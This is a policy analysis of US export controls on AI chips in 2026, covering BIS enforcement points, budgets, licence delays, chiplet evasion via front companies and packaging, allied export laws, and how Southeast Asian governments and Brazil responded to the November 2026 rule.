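BIS cannot apply a system limit to a data centre that a Chinese company builds in China from Chinese parts. It has no export to refuse, no foreign operator to threaten with the loss of future supplies and no right to send in inspectors. US officials still claim some legal authority over the chips. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend processors anywhere could violate US rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The warning may discourage a data centre in Malaysia from using them, but BIS has little means of enforcing it in China.

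Huawei's 384-processor systems can already reach the scale that BIS wants to restrict abroad. Each has a combined TPP of about 4.8 million, so three in one building would exceed the 12 million threshold. Customers had more than 1,000 of these systems in use by September 2026. A limit on foreign data centres gives Chinese companies another reason to buy them.

Rhodium Group estimated how much this matters by comparing the computing power installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies in 2030. Its strict scenario combines enforcement against remote access and smuggling with an end to H200 licences, so the results do not isolate the effect of the data-centre rule.

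| China's own chip production | US lead under a more permissive policy | US lead under strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Grows slowly | 5 times | 17 times |
| Grows quickly | 3 times | 5 times |

Strict enforcement more than triples the US lead if Chinese production grows slowly, but increases it by about two-thirds if production grows quickly. With fast growth, the lead under strict enforcement is no larger than it would be under the permissive policy with slow growth.

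## What does enforcement cost, and who bears it?

BIS can police AI chips most cheaply at the foundries, because only about five companies outside China make logic dies at 16/14 nanometres or below. Much of the cost falls on those foundries' smaller customers, who have to show that an ordinary chip is not part of an AI processor. Policing finished chips, packages or data centres would mean watching more companies, and BIS has few staff.

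| Point of control | Firms to watch | What they can measure | Who checks | Lawful trade caught | Cheapest way round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished chips | A few designers and their many resellers, plus 38 to 150 illicit sellers in China by Epoch AI's assumption | TPP, density, serial numbers | Sellers, and 25 BIS officers abroad | AI servers for honest buyers in restricted countries, and gaming cards with a TPP of 4,800 or more | Smuggling, at 1.5 to 2 times the normal price |
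| Dies and wafers | About 5 foundries | Process, die area, number of wafers, estimated transistors | Foundries, with quarterly reports to BIS | Phone and car chips at 16/14 nm or below from designers without trusted status | A front company in an allied country |
| Packaging | 24 approved OSATs, 3 large HBM makers and an open-ended number of unlisted packagers | Transistors per package, number of HBM stacks | OSATs and HBM suppliers | Laptop and server processors with several dies | Joining the dies in China, with stockpiled or salvaged HBM |
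| Data centres | Unknown, but 1,360 sites at the limit could hold all the computing power Chinese companies use abroad | Total TPP, hours per customer, electricity | Operators and chip suppliers | Ordinary cloud services for Chinese-owned businesses | Renting from several operators, each below 12 million TPP |

Finished chips are the hardest to track, although they are the easiest to measure. Epoch AI's estimate of 5.9 million Nvidia processors for 2026 works out to 236,000 for each BIS officer abroad. Many of those processors stay in the United States, but the officers also have to check everything else that BIS controls.

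### BIS's budget and staff

Congress gave BIS $235 million for fiscal year 2026 (Torres, 2026, *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*), $68 million less than the agency had requested (BIS, 2025). For fiscal year 2027, BIS asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, according to *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*, by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, while its funded positions rose from 403 to 585. But most of the increase came in 2022 and 2023, and BIS spent that money mainly on controls against Russia and a new office for the security of communications technology. GAO also found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and assessed its staffing needs one budget at a time.

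The largest item in the 2027 request is $151.9 million for 290 more special agents and for raising the number of export control officers abroad from 25 to over 65, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*. *More Guards, No Guides* criticises the request for offering nothing to improve licensing or guidance, which is a little too harsh, since Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg report that 38 new engineers would help with licence decisions and testify in criminal cases. For chiplets, the engineers may be more useful than the same number of agents, because someone has to judge what an unfamiliar die could be used to build.

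Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that the new agents would pay for themselves through fines (Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026)). Each new agent or officer would cost about $460,000 a year. In 2023, BIS fined the American hard drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling drives to Huawei, enough to fund all the new posts for almost two years. In 2025, the design software company Cadence agreed to pay about $140 million over sales to a Chinese military university. Lutnick's claim is plausible if BIS wins one case of that size every year.

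Both of those companies had assets in the United States. A front company that closes after taking delivery will probably never pay a fine, so agents who pursue the most serious evasion may bring in the least money. Kessler (2026) called the penalties imposed before the current administration "anemic" in testimony to Congress (*FY27 BIS Budget*), although the Seagate fine dates from that period.

### How long a licence takes

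BIS has 90 days to decide on a licence application or refer it to the president, including nine days for a first review and then 30 days for other agencies to make a recommendation. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* surveyed US technology exporters in early 2026. Of those surveyed, 56 percent reported an average wait of more than 180 days, and a third reported an average of 300 days or more. BIS's own average for fiscal 2023 was 38 days.

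The survey probably overstates the slowdown. Only 31 companies gave substantive answers, and CSIS reached them through trade associations that want faster licensing. BIS's 38-day average covered all its licences, while about two-thirds of the surveyed companies make semiconductors or supply that industry. Still, only 22 percent reported average waits within the legal limit, so the delays for advanced technology are probably real.

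Companies that sell mainly to China reported a median wait of 210 days for a license, compared with 135 for the others. Nvidia now releases a new generation of processors about once a year, so a 210-day wait takes up more than half of a chip's time as the newest model. Several companies told CSIS that BIS seemed to hold applications for China at the final stage while its leaders settled their policy. More licensing staff would not shorten that kind of delay.

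Just over half of the companies surveyed had lost business because of the delays. Some had hired law firms with personal connections to BIS officials just to find out what had happened to their applications. Nearly all the companies employ full-time export compliance staff, which a small chip designer may not be able to afford.

### What the official estimates count

When it issued the foundry rule in January 2025, BIS estimated that companies would file 375 more licence applications a year, at 29.4 minutes each. It also expected 1,704 other submissions, such as requests for approved status and the foundries' reports, which would take 385 hours in total. By these figures, the whole industry would spend about 570 hours a year, less than a third of one full-time employee's working year.

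The real cost is far higher than that. The estimate allows less than 14 minutes for an average submission, but a designer seeking approved status must document its ownership, record-keeping and compliance plans. In April 2026, BIS postponed the deadline for these requests because companies needed more time to prepare them.

Waiting for a licence costs more than filling in the forms. With 375 extra applications a year, about 185 will be pending at any one time if each licence takes 180 days, compared with 39 at the 2023 average of 38 days. BIS did not estimate what a delayed chip costs its designer. It also did not analyse the effect on small businesses, because the law exempts such rules from the usual procedure.

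BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) uses almost the same figure, 29.7 minutes per application. The suspended rule extends restrictions on Entity List companies to affiliates they own at least half of. Until the suspension ends on 10 January 2027, BIS has to find and list these affiliates itself. If the rule then takes effect, sellers will have to investigate who owns their customers. This matters most for goods such as ordinary die bonders, which BIS restricts mainly for listed companies, since AI chips already need a licence for any company with a Chinese parent.

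BIS's November 2026 rule leaves the ownership checks for data centres to companies. Companies can comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises them to address the 12 million TPP limit and the method of adding up linked sites.

### The industry's objections

The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), whose members account for more than 99 percent of US chip industry revenue, asked BIS to narrow the foundry rule. Its main request was to exempt chips with fewer than 10 billion transistors, which it considered unlikely to be used for training AI.

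Exempting dies with few transistors is reasonable for chips sold on their own. But one tenth of an H100 has about 8 billion transistors, so an exemption for each die would let through parts that a buyer could join into a controlled processor. The association offered a narrower exemption that would not cover chips with HBM or an equivalent, such as connections between dies. This would solve most of the problem, because chiplets need dense connections to work as one processor. The foundry would have to recognise those connections in the design, or the customer would have to declare them.

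The association also wanted an exemption for multi-project wafers, on which several customers share the cost of making prototypes. It argued that each die's transistor count is fixed once the foundry cuts the wafer, which reduces the risk of someone building the dies into a more powerful chip. That argument fails for chiplets, because joining dies raises the total transistor count without changing any individual die.

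A limit on quantity would be a better safeguard, and the association suggested 600 bare dies or 10 wafers per production run for each customer. If each die were a tenth of an H100, 600 dies would make at most 60 processors, with a combined TPP of about 950,000, while 10 full wafers would make about 600 processors. Prototypes share their wafers with other designs, so 10 wafers would yield far fewer in practice, but a limit in dies is still clearly safer than one in wafers.

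Some of the other objections concern practical problems that BIS could fix without weakening the rule:

- **Timing.** A foundry needs an approved packaging company's attestation before it ships the wafer, when the package does not yet exist. BIS could accept the planned transistor count and require the packaging company to confirm it afterwards.
- **Dummy transistors.** Designers add transistors with no function so that the layers of a chip come out evenly. BIS's formula uses only die area and process density, so these transistors affect the result only when a foundry counts from the design file.
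- **Test chips.** Foundries send chips to packaging companies to check their own processes and then get them back. Such chips never reach a customer, so exempting them would carry little risk.

The association's request about subsidiaries is harder to grant. It wanted an approved packaging company's attestation to cover the company's plants in arms-embargoed countries, arguing that foreign rivals would otherwise take the work. But the Chinese government could press a foreign company's plant in China to give false information. BIS kept Chinese packaging companies off the list because of the same risk.

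### Smaller designers and Korean companies

이 reports that small and medium-sized designers were the main users of the attestation routes that BIS closed to certain countries in its November 2026 amendment. A start-up in Singapore with a 12-nanometre camera chip of 5 billion transistors could previously rely on its foundry or packaging company to confirm the transistor count. Now either the start-up needs approved status or its foundry needs a licence.

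Approval costs a small company more per chip sold. Suppose the legal fees and staff time come to $200,000. That is $4 per chip for a company that sells 50,000 chips, but 4 cents for one that sells 5 million. A start-up may also run out of money while it waits for approval.

Korean companies could lose work as a result. Six of the 24 approved OSATs are Korean: Samsung, Doosan Tesna, LB Semicon, Nepes, SFA Semicon and Steco. They can no longer clear chips from the designers the amendment covers by counting transistors. Samsung may lose both foundry and packaging orders.

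Customers with the simplest chips are the most likely to leave. A Malaysian designer who needs only a 14-nanometre process could order from SMIC, which would give more business to a company the United States wants to hold back. A designer of 3-nanometre chips has no such option and is more likely to wait for approval.

### Catching too much or too little

BIS can make two kinds of error with an order for dies. It can stop an honest one, or let through one that hides parts for an AI processor. Let *p* be the probability that an order hides such parts, *M* the harm from letting it through and *D* the harm from stopping an honest order. Stopping the order is worthwhile when

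*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Suppose foundries receive 1,000 orders a year and five of them are disguised. Stopping all 1,000 makes sense only if missing a disguised order does more than 199 times as much harm as stopping an honest one. Now suppose that 900 of the honest orders come from designers that BIS trusts and lets through. Five of the remaining 100 orders are disguised, so stopping all 100 makes sense only if missing a disguised order does more than 19 times as much harm as stopping an honest one.

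BIS uses its lists of trusted companies in this way. It wrote in 2025 that designers based in Taiwan and the allied countries bring in the vast majority of foundries' revenue, so the presumption does not affect most trade. The benefit depends on how carefully BIS vets the companies it lists, because foundries do not check for disguised orders from trusted designers.

A lower performance limit would not separate the two kinds of order nearly as well. Apple rates the AI unit in its 2023 phone processor at 35 trillion operations a second. If those are 8-bit operations, the unit has a TPP of 280. A limit of 280 would catch that phone chip, but an H100 cut into 57 pieces would still pass, at 277 each. Joining 57 dies would be much harder than joining ten. Even if each die had a 99 percent chance of surviving assembly, only about 56 percent of packages would work. A low limit would make evasion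 more expensive, but BIS would have to find another way to exempt phones.

The presumption avoids that problem by covering every advanced die and exempting certain customers rather than certain products. A phone chip is exempt if Apple or MediaTek designed it, but may need a licence if an unknown company did.

### What a foundry can learn about a design

BIS responds to complaints about cost by saying that only a few foundries can make controlled AI chips, and that these foundries can check a much larger number of designers and packaging companies. It calls the burden minimal and says the foundries are in the best position to provide the information. This is convincing for facts a foundry already has, such as its process, the die size and the number of wafers the customer ordered. Collecting the same facts from every designer would take BIS much longer.

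Limited information makes the foundry's job difficult. A contract may bar it from analysing the design file. The transistor formula works without the file but doesn't show what the transistors do. If another company packages the die, the foundry also has to rely on that company for the total transistor count.

BIS could require every contract for advanced dies to let the foundry count the transistors and look for connections to other dies. Designers would have reason to object, especially Samsung's customers, because Samsung also designs its own chips. To protect their secrets, an independent laboratory could test sample dies instead, much as US laboratories must test H200s before they go to China. But a laboratory testing a die with one tenth of an H100's performance would measure a TPP of 1,580 and clear the die, unless the laboratory also knew what the customer planned to build.

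The customer's identity is harder still to verify. A well-prepared front company will have acceptable answers for the vetting form. TSMC knew the process, size and number of the dies it made for Sophgo, but it could not tell from those facts that the dies would go to Huawei. To find that out, someone has to trace company ownership and visit the places where the dies end up, which is work for BIS's analysts and its 25 officers abroad.

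## Will the countries that make and package chips take part?

The United States can control finished AI processors largely through its own companies, because Nvidia and a few other American firms design most of the leading ones. Controls on parts depend much more on other governments. Several of them have restricted the machines that make advanced wafers, and some now help the US government track finished AI chips. But their known controls barely cover small dies or the machines that join them.

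The number of governments Washington needs depends on which part it wants to control. SK Hynix and Samsung together had 91 percent of the HBM market in 2023, so Washington needs only South Korea to agree to a control on HBM. For advanced dies, it needs Taiwan and South Korea. For bonding machines, it needs at least the Netherlands, Germany, Austria, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, because any one of them could supply what the others refuse to export.

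### What allied laws allow

Most allied export control laws grew out of international agreements against the spread of weapons. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, written in early 2025, found that allies can generally add advanced chips and chipmaking machines to their national control lists, but lack most of the other powers BIS uses.

| Power | United States | Netherlands | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
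|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control items outside international lists | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Restrict sales to named companies | Yes, through the Entity List | Only through sanctions | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| Restrict unlisted items because of their use | Weapons, military uses and advanced chipmaking | Weapons and military uses, possibly more under EU law | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses | Weapons and military uses |
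| Restrict services by citizens and companies | Weapons and advanced chipmaking in China | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction | Weapons of mass destruction |
| Control goods made abroad | Yes | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent | No real equivalent |

*Export control powers in early 2025, according to CSIS.*

A government's lack of power to control exports by their use matters most for chiplets, because a bonding machine or a small die is an ordinary product until someone uses it to build an AI processor. A government that can act only on listed items has to restrict every bonder or none. A Dutch company could know that its machine will join dies for AI processors and still not need a Dutch licence, unless the machine is listed or the buyer has a military purpose. US rules may not cover the sale either, since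 BIS generally exempts ordinary die bonders shipped from the Netherlands.

Companies can also avoid a national control list by moving production abroad. In July 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. According to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS, Japanese companies made the chemicals at their South Korean subsidiaries instead. Packaging toolmakers could easily do the same. Besi, a Dutch maker of die bonders, already builds machines in Malaysia and China.

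### What the governments have adopted

**The Netherlands** has done the most to restrict exports of wafer-making machines. In 2019 it let a licence to export one of ASML's most advanced lithography machines to China expire, and ASML never shipped the machine. In September 2023 it began requiring licences for some older-generation machines, using a provision of EU law that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security. It added two more ASML models in September 2024 and some measuring and inspection equipment in April 2025. None of these steps targeted packaging. China provided more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024, so each extension reduces the company's sales.

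The Dutch government also learned how China can use packaging to retaliate. In September 2025 it issued an order giving itself powers over Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips, because it feared the company's Chinese owner would move technology abroad. China blocked exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan, which handled most of the company's output, and carmakers in several countries ran short of parts. The Dutch government suspended the order in November. Nexperia's chips are not AI chips, but a government that considers restricting exports of packaging machines to China has to expect a similar response.

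Japan put 23 types of chipmaking equipment under licence in July 2023, mostly machines for processing wafers. Its licensing is less strict than America's. CSIS cites a report that Japan would not start from a presumption of denial, whereas BIS generally does for China. Japan's list of restricted foreign companies covers only those involved in weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses. In October 2025 Japan widened its controls on unlisted goods that could contribute to conventional weapons, but these controls still apply only where there is a military purpose. Tokyo Electron, which makes both wafer-processing and wafer-bonding machines, earned about two-fifths of its revenue in China in the year to March 2025.

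**South Korea** has relied less on export controls than on a law that protects industrial technology. The government has used the law many times to stop Korean companies from transferring know-how to China, even where no weapons were involved. The law can keep an HBM production method in the country, but it is meant to protect Korean companies from competitors, and selling finished HBM does not reveal the method. Limits on HBM sales to China have come from the US government.

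Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's largest chip companies, run memory factories and packaging plants in China and need American equipment to maintain the factories. BIS let them import it under a standing authorisation until the end of 2025, then switched to annual approvals. The renewals give Washington a regular opportunity to press the companies, and their dependence on both China and the United States gives Seoul a reason to avoid a dispute with either.

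**Taiwan** comes closest to the American approach. CSIS wrote in early 2025 that no ally had publicly restricted sales to Chinese AI and chip companies by name. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to its list of restricted customers, so Taiwanese companies now need a licence to supply them. Taiwan also limits the help its citizens and companies can give China's chip industry. Its list of protected core technologies includes manufacturing processes at 14 nanometres and below and some advanced packaging, so illegally passing these to China is a serious crime. Taiwan wants to keep its lead for security and commercial reasons, so it needs little persuading. But a restricted-customer list would not have caught Sophgo's order, because TSMC did not know Huawei was behind it.

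**Malaysia** does about 13 percent of the world's chip packaging and testing, by a common estimate. Since July 2025 it has required a permit, with 30 days' notice, to export or tranship high-performance AI chips of US origin. That requirement presumably doesn't cover a small die on its way to a packaging plant. In a trade agreement signed in October 2025, Malaysia also promised to cooperate with US export controls. It has an interest in keeping both American and Chinese investors. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) puts data-centre investment there since 2021 at nearly $100 billion.

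### American rules for foreign companies

The United States can apply its own rules to foreign companies instead of relying on foreign laws. The foreign direct product rule already covers advanced chips made abroad. In December 2024 BIS extended it to listed chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin integrated circuit. BIS counts chips made with American machines as American in origin, so CSIS concludes that practically every chip in the world qualifies. A single controller chip can therefore bring a Korean etching machine under US rules.

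Applying US export rules directly to foreign-made chips is fast and does not depend on the slowest ally. When BIS restricted foreign-made chips for Huawei in May 2020, TSMC stopped taking the company's orders without waiting for a new Taiwanese law. BIS controlled Korean HBM in the same way in December 2024, and left open the possibility of exempting South Korea if it adopted equivalent controls.

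Both cases also show where the approach fails. Huawei later obtained more than 2 million TSMC dies through Sophgo. Samsung's HBM2E reportedly reached China attached to weak logic dies, in packages the limits did not cover. Foreign companies have strong reasons to obey BIS when they recognise a restricted sale, because they need American equipment and customers. They have less reason to look for sales the rules have missed, and a foreign government that has not adopted the control has no duty to look.

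The November 2026 rule tries to give governments a reason. BIS says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and will consider four types of response:

- restrictions on imports from the country
- new licence requirements for advanced chips
- a lower status in the US export control system
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for foreign companies and people involved in the evasion

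A lower status would matter most to close allies. Because their governments belong to trusted country groups, their companies can use exceptions to many licence requirements, and their chip designers can obtain authorised status under the foundry rule. Malaysia is outside the groups whose designers can obtain that status, so a lower status would hurt it less than import restrictions would. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim put Malaysia's exports to the United States at 100 billion ringgit, or about $24 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026).

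BIS can act under the rule without defining how much evasion is too much, and the rule's summary gives no threshold. That leaves BIS free to exempt a government it needs, but it also gives governments less guidance on what they have to do. A list of minimum steps, such as recording who imports advanced dies and admitting BIS inspectors to packaging plants, would be easier to follow.

### How the five newly listed countries responded

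Five countries now need licences for advanced chips, and none has announced retaliation. Each has publicly accepted the rule to some degree or started to study it, although Malaysia has refused part of what it believes Washington wants.

**Singapore** was the quickest to offer help. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore does not enforce other countries' export controls, but will act against businesses that use it to evade them and will help US officials carry out checks. *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use* (Tham, 2026) reports that Singapore had already helped with such checks in June 2025, when BIS inspected goods and documents at Megaspeed. Singapore's own investigation concerned possible false declarations about server purchases, which would break Singaporean law regardless of US rules. In a statement quoted in *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*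 (Ang, 2026), the government stressed the country's international reputation.

Physical inspections in Singapore can find only part of the trade. Customers there accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's reported revenue, but only 1 percent of the chips stayed for use in the country, according to the 2025 figures Tham gives. Most never entered Singapore. A front company there could likewise order dies in Taiwan and have them delivered to a packaging plant in Malaysia. Singaporean officials could check the company's ownership and accounts, but would have no dies to inspect.

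**Malaysia** went from accepting the requirements to bargaining over them within two weeks. On 18 November its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that data-centre operators should comply. The government was investigating alleged re-exports and planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once the US government officially explained the requirements, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026).

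By 1 December Johari was complaining that Malaysia could not enforce the rule because it did not know who was buying the chips. *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (The News International, 2026) reports that he asked Washington for the importers' names. The request is reasonable, since Nvidia and BIS have sales records that Malaysian customs officers lack. The officers would have even more trouble with bare dies, which may carry no recognisable name or serial number.

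Anwar told parliament the same day that Malaysia would accept conditions on American companies but not on others. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) quotes him describing a US demand that American companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. BIS's summary of the November rule contains no such condition, so he may have meant a demand from separate trade talks. He said Malaysia would not agree to anything that stopped Chinese companies from investing there and making chips "for their own markets".

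That refusal matters more for chiplets than the dispute over data centres does. The Penang packaging plant that AMD sold to Tongfu is Chinese-owned and can already package large processors. If such a plant joined small dies into an AI processor for China, US rules would require a licence for the finished chip, but BIS would need Malaysian help to find out. Anwar has offered to cooperate on American companies, which BIS can already reach, but not on the companies where BIS most needs help.

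Anwar has since ordered two ministers to ask chip manufacturers how the restrictions will affect them, saying that tens of thousands of workers could be affected. He has also discussed the rule with Singapore and wants Southeast Asian governments to take a common position. That would help them bargain for licences, but Singapore and Malaysia have different interests. Singapore mainly wants to protect its standing as a place to do business, while Malaysia also has factories and Chinese investors to protect.

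**Indonesia** promised a single national position, stronger enforcement and talks with Washington. Antara News' *Indonesia prepares 3 measures to address US AI chip export controls* (2026) reports that Communications Minister Meutya Hafid urged data centres to know their customers and what they compute. Hafid also said the rule doesn't cover recommender systems or most AI services the public uses. That seems too optimistic, because the exemption for recommender systems in BIS's summary applies to the restriction on serving Chinese companies. Indonesia itself is on the list, so an Indonesian operator would apparently still need a licence to import the chips.

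**Thailand** was calmer. Its commerce minister thought the effect might be small, and her ministry stressed that the rule requires case-by-case licences and is not a ban, according to Bangkokbiznews's *“ศุภจี” เร่งประเมินผลกระทบสหรัฐฯ คุมส่งออกชิป AI* (2026). The finance ministry expected some delay in obtaining chips but saw no reason to panic. It argued that the rule fitted Thailand's own efforts to bring order to its data-centre industry, according to Posttoday's *สันติธาร ชี้สหรัฐคุมชิป AI* (2026).

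Brazil is an odd addition to a list of Southeast Asian trading hubs. *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (The Brazilian Report, 2026) notes that the rule never explains why Brazil is there, and suggests that the reason is a large data centre project in the port of Pecém that TikTok plans to use. The Brazilian government responded first by assessing the rule's effects (*Governo Lula avalia impacto de restrição dos EUA à importação de chips*, Jornal de Brasília, 2026). It has a direct interest because it wants to buy a supercomputer. *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil por suspeita de desvio* (Queiroz, 2026) adds that the rule could affect private data centres that Brazil is encouraging through a scheme called Redata.

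The exemption for companies with American headquarters makes the rule easier to enforce but less welcome to these governments. An American cloud company can bring chips into Brazil without a licence, but the Brazilian government needs a licence to buy the same chips.

Private companies reacted more strongly than the governments. In late November, Dell and Supermicro told customers in the four Southeast Asian countries that Nvidia was not allowing their server orders to ship, according to a Financial Times report relayed by Antara News. The rule requires licences for these sales but does not ban them, so Nvidia apparently went further than it had to, at least for a time. BIS can thus stop finished processors quickly through one American company, but it has no equivalent way to stop a die that a foreign designer orders from a foreign foundry and sends to a foreign packaging company.

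### An agreement among suppliers

The supplier countries could instead adopt the same controls and enforce them at home. A Dutch customs officer can stop a machine before it leaves the country, whereas BIS may learn of the sale only afterwards. Companies in every supplier country would also face the same restrictions. If only American companies have to refuse an order for packaging machines, a Dutch or Japanese competitor gets the business and the Chinese buyer loses little.

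The Wassenaar Arrangement, the existing international agreement on sensitive civilian technology, is a poor place to agree on new chip controls. Every member, including Russia, has to approve any addition to its control lists. Members usually vote on additions once a year, and CSIS estimates that an addition can take up to three years. Nvidia would release about three generations of processors in that time. In Wassenaar's founding document, the members also agreed not to direct it against any state, so they could not openly adopt a control aimed at China.

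A smaller group of countries can act faster, but even the best example, the Dutch and Japanese equipment controls of 2023, gave China time to prepare. Both countries announced their controls in March. Japan's took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September. In June and July, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment, most of it from those two countries, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. A publicly negotiated control on bonding machines would probably set off the same kind of buying.

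The 2023 agreement also left gaps. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce Department official, told the Senate that Dutch and Japanese citizens could keep supporting advanced chip factories in China, and that neither country would match the US Entity List or restrict supplies to Chinese toolmakers. A similar agreement on packaging would therefore have to cover repairs, software and components as well as complete machines. Otherwise a Chinese company could keep its existing bonders running and buy foreign parts to build more.

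The United States would also need a steadier policy. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that frequent changes in Washington make it hard for the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan to plan. The US government scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule in 2025 and then allowed some H200 sales to China with a 25 percent tariff, while members of Congress pushed for tighter controls. A Dutch minister who asks a toolmaker to give up Chinese customers has to explain why Nvidia can still apply to sell in China.

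Chatham House also doubts that chips remain a reliable point of control, because better software lets developers do more with fewer of them. That argument applies equally to controls agreed with allies. Chatham House's case for cooperation does not depend on whether chips are a reliable point of control, since companies can use gaps between national rules whether those rules cover chips or something else.

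Congress has considered pressing allies to take part. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, and the Chip Security Act would require companies to check that AI chips stay where they are authorised to be. The MATCH Act, another 2026 bill, would give allies a limited time to adopt controls on chipmaking equipment similar to the American ones, after which the United States would apply its own rules to their companies. The deadline would combine the two strategies, but Chinese buyers could stock up before it arrived. The bill mainly targets wafer-making equipment, so it would do little to restrict the joining of dies unless Congress or BIS added packaging machines.

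BIS already uses a milder version. It exempts 33 countries from much of its extended jurisdiction over foreign-made equipment, partly because some of them have their own controls. The exemption gives South Korea a reason to adopt similar controls. For packaging, though, BIS granted the exemption too early, because it did not first require the exempt countries to restrict the die bonders and wafer bonders that the exemption covers.

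### Designing out American technology

Wider controls could also push customers and suppliers away from American products. Reinsch's CSIS column describes how companies can *design out* an American product by replacing it with one from another country, or *design around* it by developing a different technology that makes it unnecessary. Both reduce the sales that fund American research. Reinsch argues that, in the long term, this could harm US security more than the controls help it, because the American lead depends on companies that can afford to keep innovating.

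Two years after the October 2022 controls, he found that chip companies had lost little revenue and toolmakers had lost more, and he expected the losses to grow. His evidence on technology came mainly from the packaging study that two American equipment makers had funded. YMTC's bonded memory and Huawei's stacked designs show that Chinese companies can work around some restrictions. They are weaker evidence that the controls led these companies to work on packaging, because packaging was becoming more important everywhere.

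Defenders of the controls reply that China had decided to replace American technology long before 2022. It founded its state semiconductor fund in 2014. CSIS accepts that the controls did not change this policy. Reinsch believes they accelerated it, but he also describes an emerging consensus that they held China back in the short term. In 2025, after the US government agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 again, Chinese officials discouraged companies from buying it. Looser controls would therefore not necessarily win back the market.

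Foreign suppliers have a separate reason to avoid American parts. If a Korean toolmaker could escape US rules by replacing a few components, American component makers would lose sales and BIS would lose its influence over the tool. The December 2024 rule makes escape much harder, because the toolmaker would have to replace every chip made with American equipment. But the rule's breadth also gives Chinese toolmakers an advantage, because they can sell inside China without asking BIS for permission.

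The objection is stronger for some parts than for others. Controls on bonding machines would guarantee customers for Chinese toolmakers that already have working products, and American, Dutch and Japanese companies would lose sales. The objection is weaker for HBM because CXMT already had more potential customers in late 2026 than it could supply. Buyers in the five newly listed countries also have few alternatives to Nvidia for now, since Huawei, the obvious one, cannot meet demand even in China.
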